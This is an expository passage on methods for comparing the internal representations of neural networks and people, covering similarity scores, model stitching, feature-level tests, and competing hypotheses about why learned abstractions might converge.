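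Subtraction can also make networks that share features look different. Suppose two networks both rely on colour, and colour accounts for most of the similarity between the raw images. Subtracting K₀ would then remove most of what the networks have in common.

### Comparing features one at a time

Mahner and colleagues' comparison of VGG-16 with people showed how much a single score can hide. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, present a more general way to split a similarity table into dimensions. The method looks for a table W, with one row per item and one column per dimension, such that

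S ≈ WWᵀ

where S is the similarity table and no entry of W is negative. Because the dimensions can only add to one another, each tends to collect items with something in common, such as being round or alive. To choose the number of dimensions, the method hides part of S and finds the number that best predicts the hidden entries. In simulations, it recovered the true dimensions well when each item belonged to only a few, and less well when they overlapped heavily. It also works on human judgments, macaque and fMRI recordings, and the activity of networks.

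Testing a property against its best-matching dimension works well when large features mask small ones. If four independent properties contribute equally to a similarity table, a table built from one of them correlates with the full table at only about 0.5, even without noise. For a property that accounts for 5% of the table's variance, the correlation is 0.22. The single-dimension test avoids this dilution, and in simulations it detected the true properties at noise levels where RSA missed them.

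Factorisation does not remove second-order confounds, because it starts from the same similarity table as RSA. For example, if the items are two round red ones and two square blue ones, a shape detector and a colour detector produce identical tables, so factorisation finds the same dimensions in both.

Other methods start from the activity itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each direction as a concept. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two ways such dictionaries could match. Under "translation", the dictionaries can be used to convert one system's activity into the other's. Under "concept consistency", an input activates the same concepts in both systems. Each property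 implies the other under ideal conditions, but neither reliably did so in their experiments. One network's activity may therefore predict another's well even when their concepts do not correspond.

Dhimoila and colleagues checked their alignment score against human judgment. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one system, then chose which of two sets of images came from the corresponding concept in another. When the alignment score was high, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for dictionaries trained without alignment. An increase of that size would raise a 50% success rate to 73%.

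Two different features can get the same label. The images that most strongly activate a fur detector and an outline detector could all show dogs, and people would call both features "dog". People also describe the same feature differently. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Different people's descriptions of the same feature typically had a similarity score between 0.43 and 0.52, where identical descriptions would score 1. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed least on how to describe them.

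Even concept consistency depends on the inputs. If fur and outline always occur together in the images, a fur detector and an outline detector will activate on the same images and count as the same concept.

### Changing a network from the inside

The tests so far observe a network's responses, but researchers can also change its activity directly. Lampinen and colleagues moved the parity networks' activity along one feature's direction, which changed only the answer about that feature. To compare two networks, a researcher could find the direction for shape in each, move each network's activity along its own direction, and check whether their answers change in the same way. This test measures how a feature affects a network's answers, regardless of how much of the variance in activity it explains.

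The result is hard to interpret unless the direction isolates one feature. The average difference in activity between photographs of dogs and ships reflects fur and metal as well as outline, so moving activity along it would change texture and shape together. The direction has to come from images in which the features vary independently, as they did in the parity experiments. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may represent the same feature in several places.

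Doshi and colleagues changed a model's attention mechanism instead of a direction. The model, DINOv2, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. When the researchers let each patch in the middle layers attend only to its near neighbours, the anagram score fell sharply. When they blocked the near neighbours and left the distant patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2's ability to recognise the objects therefore depends on relating distant parts of the image.

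### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching is another way to compare networks. Researchers take the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), freeze both, and train a simple linear layer between them. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver, they count the two networks as compatible at that layer and often take this as a sign that both represent similar information.

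Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this interpretation on networks that relied on known cues in images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to recognise the colour while the digit varied. They then trained and tested the stitch on images in which colour and digit always went together. The colour network was compatible with the digit network at every layer they tried.

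A further experiment removed the digits altogether, because the colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Its sender was trained on plain patches of colour and then stitched, again using only patches of colour, to a receiver that had learned grey digits. The receiver was 99% accurate on its own task, and the combined network reached 100% at every layer, although the images contained no digits.

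Smith and colleagues also ran larger tests with ResNet-50. The table shows accuracy for a join early in the network and for one just before the final classifier. "Stylized" refers to a network trained on ImageNet pictures with painted-on textures, which forces it to rely more on shape.

| Sender → receiver | Early join | Late join | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
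| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |

The last two rows are clear false matches, because a network for photographs has little in common with one for birdsong, and the noise represents nothing. Smith and colleagues argue that stitching needs only well-separated clusters. If the sender maps all red images to one place and all green images to another, the linear layer can move each cluster to where the receiver represents a particular digit. When they made the noise clusters less distinct, accuracy fell.

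Stitching also produces false mismatches. The Stylized network failed as a sender to the ImageNet network, but Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to its weaker performance on its own task. In other cases, the linear layer may have needed more training.

Stitching is not fully independent of similarity scores either. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows how to bound a stitched network's error using kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. A successful stitch therefore only weakly confirms a high CKA score.

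*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to Smith and colleagues by arguing that ordinary stitching does not account for what each network ignores. It proposes a stricter objective that requires the combined network to reproduce both the receiver's answers and its internal activity from the join up to the last hidden layer. Researchers can run a simpler check with decorrelated stimuli by training the stitch on images in which colour and digit go together, then testing it on digits with random colours. A sender that registers only colour should fail this test.

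### Which tests work on people

People can take part in any test that changes only the stimulus, but researchers cannot edit activity or rewire connections in a human brain as they can in a network.

| Test | Use with people |
| --- | --- |
| Decorrelated stimuli | Yes, with answers, similarity judgments or brain recordings |
| Controversial stimuli | Yes, if the images come from models |
| Metamers | Partly: people can judge a model's metamers, but finding human ones takes a search guided by their responses |
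| Subtracting a confound | Yes, on any table of judgments or brain responses |
| Similarity factorisation | Yes, on the same tables |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not at the scale used for networks, since Colin and colleagues trained theirs on over a million images |
| Moving activity along a feature's direction | No, because available methods of brain stimulation are too coarse |
| Stitching | One way at most: recorded activity could feed a network's late layers, but a network cannot feed the later stages of a person's visual system |

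When researchers compare a person with a model, the closest substitute for changing a feature internally is to change it in the image and see whether both respond similarly. Burgert and colleagues did this by breaking up the parts of objects.

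## From a similarity score to a shared abstraction

Arguments from a similarity score to a shared concept usually take several steps at once. For a person and an image classifier, the steps are:

1. The score is high on the images tested.
2. So the two representational geometries match on those images.
3. So they would also match on other images.
4. So the person and the classifier use the same features.
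5. So those features are abstractions on which many kinds of mind converge.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about step 5. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post asked whether one could test it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommendations. Wentworth answered that the hypothesis is about the structures systems use internally, and that two systems can behave identically with very different structures. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the hypothesis is true, which is part of the appeal of RSA and CKA. But their scores measure only what systems encode, so a high score doesn't show that the systems use the same structures.

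### From the tested images to other images

The step from 1 to 2 is the safest. Chance can produce a high CKA score when layers are wide and there are few inputs, but shuffling the inputs corrects for that. A score that stays high after this correction reflects a real match, although the match may involve only the largest components of activity or depend on a handful of extreme images.

Step 3 generalises from a sample. A high score on varied photographs is decent evidence about similar photographs, but poor evidence about images that separate properties which always occurred together in the sample. This inference failed for the networks with planted pixels, which matched a normal network only when the pixel was present.

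Most of the doubt about step 4 is doubt about step 3. If the geometries matched on every possible image, including a dog's outline filled with elephant skin, any change that moved one system's representation would move the other's by a corresponding amount. Both systems would therefore have to be sensitive to the same properties. Step 4 could still fail in two ways. An approximate match can leave out a small component that strongly affects the answer, and two systems can encode the same things but use them differently, as in Sweeney's pair of tasks.

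### Whether geometry is all there is to representation

A defender of the scores can deny that shared features are necessary. On a holist view of the mind, a state gets its content from its relations to the system's other states. Two systems with the same relations therefore represent the same things by definition, whichever image properties produced those relations. Dujmović and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiments, quoting the slogan "representation is the representation of similarities". They contrast holism with externalism, which holds that a state's content depends on what it tracks in the world. For an externalist, a state that tracks a white patch is not about dogs, however closely its distances from other states match those in a macaque's cortex.

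According to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, this dispute is older than RSA and influenced its development. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that brains represent things as positions in a space of neural activity, so one could compare two people's concepts by comparing positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, connections or experiences, so there is no common space in which to compare positions. Laakso and Cottrell then got around the technical problem by comparing the distances between positions within each network, much as RSA does. They showed that networks with different input codes and different numbers of units arrived at similar arrangements of positions.

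Churchland considered this a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that it missed the point, because the same arrangement can mean different things. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think quite different things about it.

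Holists can fairly reply that the example has only two dimensions. A real concept has relations to thousands of others, and a pattern that rich may fit only one interpretation. Research on colour gives this some support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) reproduces an earlier finding that language models trained only on text place colours at distances much like those people perceive. Such a model has never received an image of anything red, but it has learned how red relates to orange and blue. A holist can reasonably conclude that it has acquired much of the concept of red.

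However, RSA is not a purely holist method. Take the shape detector and the colour detector from the earlier example, with one item of each combination. Each system places the four items at two points, two items to a point, and the points are the same distance apart in both. As bare arrangements, the two are identical. They differ only in *which* items share a point, and RSA can register that difference because it matches the rows of the two tables by the item that caused each pattern. That is a fact about the world outside the systems. A strict holist would have to ignore it, and would count the two detectors as the same even on the crossed items. (A holist could answer that a single yes-or-no unit has too few relations to have any content.)

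Holism would also do little to support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's abstractions are summaries of information about physical systems, so whether a network has such an abstraction depends on what its internal states carry information about. Even a holist who thinks geometry is enough has to say which geometry counts, since Dujmović and colleagues found that a single network's geometry changed drastically when they removed the cue from the test images.

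### Hard tasks with few solutions

Contravariance theory provides a different defence of step 4. According to the theory, features matter, but systems that solve a hard enough task can use only a narrow range of them.

Yamins and Nayebi turn this into a bound for networks that match, up to a linear map and a constant shift, at two adjacent layers. If the earlier layer has *d* units, and no network of that design can solve the task without using the nonlinearity of at least *m* of them, then

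share of units with an individual counterpart ≥ m / d

If the task requires 700 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 70% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. If it requires only 20, only 2% are guaranteed to have one.

This argument can start from a similarity score. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two layers have a near-perfect linear CKA score, they match correspondingly well after rotation and rescaling, which is a linear map of the required kind. Near-perfect scores at two adjacent layers, on a hard task, would therefore support conclusions about individual units. But the scores must be extremely close to 1, because even layers that score 0.99 can differ completely in a small component.

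The theory assumes that both networks solve the same task on the same inputs, and that the task is hard, meaning that *m* is a large share of *d*. The result that a match spreads back to earlier layers also depends on the assumptions about minimality and learning that Yamins and Nayebi leave open. They expect *m/d* to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because larger models continue to use their extra capacity, and they speculate that saving energy pushes brains towards minimality.

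None of these assumptions explicitly excludes shortcuts. Yamins and Nayebi say only that complex tasks with natural stimuli are likely to avoid "spurious too-simple solutions". Their definition of difficulty does indirectly rule out some shortcuts. If a watermark reveals the label in every training image, a network can solve the task with very few units. That makes *m* small, so the task is not hard in the required sense, however complicated the photographs look, and the guarantee is weaker. But this means nobody can call a task hard without first establishing that it has no shortcut that needs few units. Minimality makes the problem worse, because the network with the fewest units for the watermarked task is the one that detects the watermark.

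A shortcut that takes many units to encode can satisfy all the assumptions. If encoding fur takes as many units as encoding outlines, a task that can be solved using either feature may still count as hard. Under the theorems, a fur unit could then count as the counterpart of an outline unit, because the networks are compared only on the task's own inputs.

The same-task assumption is also doubtful for people, who don't learn to see by sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The evidence on whether harder tasks increase similarity is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike across training runs, even as the weights grew less alike. But Mehta and Bonner brought networks closer to people by giving the networks an easier task.

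### Shared features that nobody discovered independently

Even if a person and a model share a feature, step 5 also requires that the feature be an abstraction, and that different minds arrive at it because of how the world is. Two networks trained on the same watermarked photographs share a watermark feature by any test, including tests that change the watermark and compare the networks' outputs. But the watermark is useless for predicting anything outside that dataset, and the networks share the feature only because they were trained on the same images.

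Much of the agreement between people and models could have a similar origin. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the models in these studies were all developed in a human-centred world. People chose what to photograph and named the categories. Where a model learned without labels, people had chosen the training method because its results suited human purposes. Most of the networks compared are also either convolutional networks or transformers, so they are a narrow sample of possible minds.

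Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that researchers often aim to build systems that reason and perform like people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either could make representations converge towards human-like ones even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The eight-class networks that matched human judgments so well are a clear case of inheritance, because their classes came from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote.

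A fair reply is that data made by people are still data about the world. A photograph of a tree records light that came from the tree, whoever took it. Networks that learn from photographs without labels also come to group images by the kind of object they show, so labels can't be the whole explanation. Photographers tend to centre objects and keep them in focus, and such choices may explain some of what these networks learn, but they hardly explain why trees form a distinct group.

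Agreement can therefore be inherited to different degrees, and one could measure how much is inherited by reducing the human contribution while keeping the environment the same. For example, images from a camera that nobody aims would remove the photographer's choices. Bosch and colleagues recommend a wider range of designs, training data and goals, and comparisons with other species and with neglected senses such as smell and echolocation. If systems that learned from such data still developed human-like features, inheritance would be a much weaker explanation.

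### Four explanations of agreement

Even if the agreement isn't inherited, there are several accounts of where it comes from, and they predict different things about features.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, systems come to share abstractions mainly because of their environment. Its defenders hold that an environment has a discrete set of good summaries, and that capable systems use them because the alternatives require vastly more computation or data. Less capable systems may use only some of them. Critics answer that two systems converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, physical limits and goals. For example, two programs might both be able to recolour a grid of 36 black or white pixels. The first scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the second for making the rim white and the centre black. If both programs must be short,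 the first will probably develop a concept of halves and the second a concept of rim and centre.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that if both programs in the grid example act on the same grid, each needs to predict the other, so a capable enough program will learn both sets of concepts. They also point to deafblind people who follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and who acquire the same concepts as everyone else through very different senses. Critics worry that the hypothesis becomes trivial if every failure to converge can be explained by a difference in senses, surroundings or goals.

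The Platonic representation hypothesis is more specific about where convergence leads. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, data and types of input approach a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. A representation that must serve many tasks has fewer possible forms, larger models are better able to find the best form, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a convergence result for an idealised world. In that world, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. When it has learned this perfectly, the dot product of its representations of *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

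K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If each makes up 10% of observations and the pair occurs 5% of the time instead of the 1% expected by chance, the value is log 5, or about 1.6. The proof assumes that every event produces exactly one observation of each type and that no two events produce the same one. Images and sentences about the same events then have the same probabilities, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarity table.

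False matches can occur even when this assumption holds. Suppose one network observes only the outlines of animals and another only their fur. If every kind of animal has its own outline and its own fur, both networks satisfy the assumption and arrive at the same table. The proof therefore covers the case where outline and fur are perfectly confounded, and the resulting match qualifies as convergence on reality. If animals with the same outline can have different fur, the assumption fails. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest that, in other cases, two representations will align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. They also expect that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts and not converge.

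Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models by comparing nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another, and language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences.

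Later work disputes how much of the geometry converges. Gröger and colleagues narrowed the claim to local neighbourhoods after their correction removed most of the growth in CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead places the limit of convergence between relations, such as which inputs are neighbours, and actual distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original hypothesis claims agreement on all distances, although its evidence concerns only neighbours, a far weaker form of agreement. They also show that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with language model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open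 question.

This debate is about step 2 and, to some extent, step 3. Neighbours, rankings and distances are relations among inputs, so even agreement on every distance in a test set would not show which features produced it.

Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt representation hypothesis is that a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, surroundings and resources, and that two systems agree where these overlap. In biology, an "Umwelt" is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. The hypothesis predicts partial agreement, with differences that are systematic and useful to each system. Bosch and colleagues reject the Platonic view that representations converge on a single endpoint, which treats differences mostly as signs that a system has not yet reached it.

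Bosch and colleagues support their view with differences between species, among people, and between people and networks. The differences between species are real, but they are weak evidence against a careful version of the Platonic hypothesis, which already allows that different senses provide different information. The differences between people and networks are more relevant. One of their main examples is that standard image classifiers rely on texture while people rely on shape, but the experiments with cleaner images suggest that this difference is smaller than researchers once believed.

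The convergent abstraction hypothesis, also from 2026, makes a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but both also have a spine. Squid have no spine, and they hunt in the same seas with a completely different body. Similarly, learners with similar data and pressures may arrive at similar abstractions, but a change in design or training could lead them to different ones. The hypothesis explains convergence by the pressures that learners share, without taking it as evidence that the abstractions are features of the world.

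An ordinary image classifier and a person agree about photographs of apples, but a faint pattern of noise can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these networks took changes that people could understand, such as adding a dark contour to a cloud to make it look like a snowy mountain. A network could therefore learn a human-like concept of a mountain, but whether it did depended on how it processed images.

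| Hypothesis | Source of agreement | Prediction about shared features | Finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural abstraction | Good summaries that the environment makes available | Capable systems use the same summaries, even with different goals | Capable systems with similar access to the world use different summaries |
| Platonic | A common statistical model of reality | Sharing grows with size, data and range of tasks | Agreement stops growing well short of a match |
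| Umwelt | Overlapping senses, goals, data and resources | Sharing is partial, and the differences are systematic | Systems with little in common converge anyway |
| Convergent abstraction | Similar data and pressures during learning | Sharing on ordinary inputs can break down elsewhere | Agreement survives large changes in design and training, and deliberate attempts to break it |

All four hypotheses predict fairly high similarity scores between current image models and people looking at ordinary photographs, so such scores can't help us choose between the hypotheses. The tests in the last column could help, but most of them need unusual images or systems.

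### From a low score to no shared abstraction

In the reverse argument, a low score implies different geometry, which implies different features, which imply that there is no shared abstraction. This argument also fails at more than one step.

Different geometry does not imply different features, as the parity networks of Lampinen and colleagues and the systems with redundant units showed. The relation that two systems have learned can also be the same when the distances are not. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simple theoretical model, that two learners with different contrastive objectives will agree on the order of the distances, given enough data, but differ in the distances themselves. (Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions.)

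Yamins and Nayebi recommend removing the effects of redundancy before computing a score, which can help. They predict that regression will track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA does among networks that perform well. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi note that many of the networks in that study had random filters and performed poorly.

Systems that use different features can still share an abstraction. One birdwatcher may know robins by their song and another by their red breast, so a comparison based only on photographs might suggest that they have little in common. But once each has identified a robin, both reason from the same summary and expect the same kind of nest, the same food and the same behaviour in winter.

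This possibility also makes a false match harder to interpret. A classifier that recognises dogs by their fur and a person who recognises them by their outline might still share an abstraction of dogs. The network that detected a pixel did not, because the pixel's position carried no information about dogs beyond the label the experimenters had assigned. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what a system does after it identifies the animal. If changing its internal state for "dog" alters its further predictions in the way a person's would change, the abstraction is probably shared, even if the cues differ. An image classifier that outputs only a label makes few further predictions to check.

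A low score is more informative if the candidate features vary independently in the images, simple readouts also fail to recover the feature from one of the systems, and both systems had the chance to learn it. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis insist on the last condition, because someone who has never encountered snow may have no concept of it even if snow is a natural category.

### How far a score should change one's mind

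A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of images matters. Suppose that, before any comparison, the probability that a person and a model rely on the same features is 0.5. If they do, a high score on ordinary photographs has a probability of 0.9. If they don't, it has a probability of 0.6, because outline, texture and colour all follow the same broad categories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of shared features after a high score is

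(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The score raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6. If the images are instead decorrelated stimuli, so that systems with different features get a high score only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

| Result | Probability if features are shared | Probability if they are not | Probability of shared features afterwards |
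| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High score, ordinary photographs | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| High score, decorrelated stimuli | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Low score, ordinary photographs | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Low score, decorrelated stimuli | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

With these numbers, a low score on ordinary photographs changes the probability of shared features more than a high score does. This assumes that systems with shared features rarely score low. If they score highly on ordinary photographs only 60% of the time, they are no more likely to do so than systems without shared features, and neither a high nor a low score is evidence about whether the features are shared.

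Theoretical arguments affect the starting probability. Someone persuaded by contravariance theory might start at 0.8. A high score on ordinary photographs would then raise that to 0.86, so most of their confidence would come from the theory.

Repeating the comparison adds less evidence when the studies share a confound. If ten high scores were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and together they would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. But if all ten studies use photographs in which fur and outline go together, the same confound can produce all ten scores. In the extreme case where the first high score guarantees the rest, the first raises the probability to 0.6 and the other nine leave it unchanged.

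To interpret a high similarity score, researchers need to know how likely such a score is when the features differ. They can estimate this by training control networks on chosen features, confirming which features the networks use, and running them on the same images as the model they want to test. If a network that relies only on texture scores nearly as high against people as the model does, a high score is likely on those images even when the features differ, so the model's score is weak evidence that it uses shape.

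Step 5 needs a separate calculation. Even if the probability of shared features reaches 0.9, sharing is about as likely when a model has inherited a feature from human labels and captions as when it has found the feature in the world. The ratio of these two probabilities is then close to 1. Only a difference in what the systems learned from could change that ratio, so better stimuli will not help.
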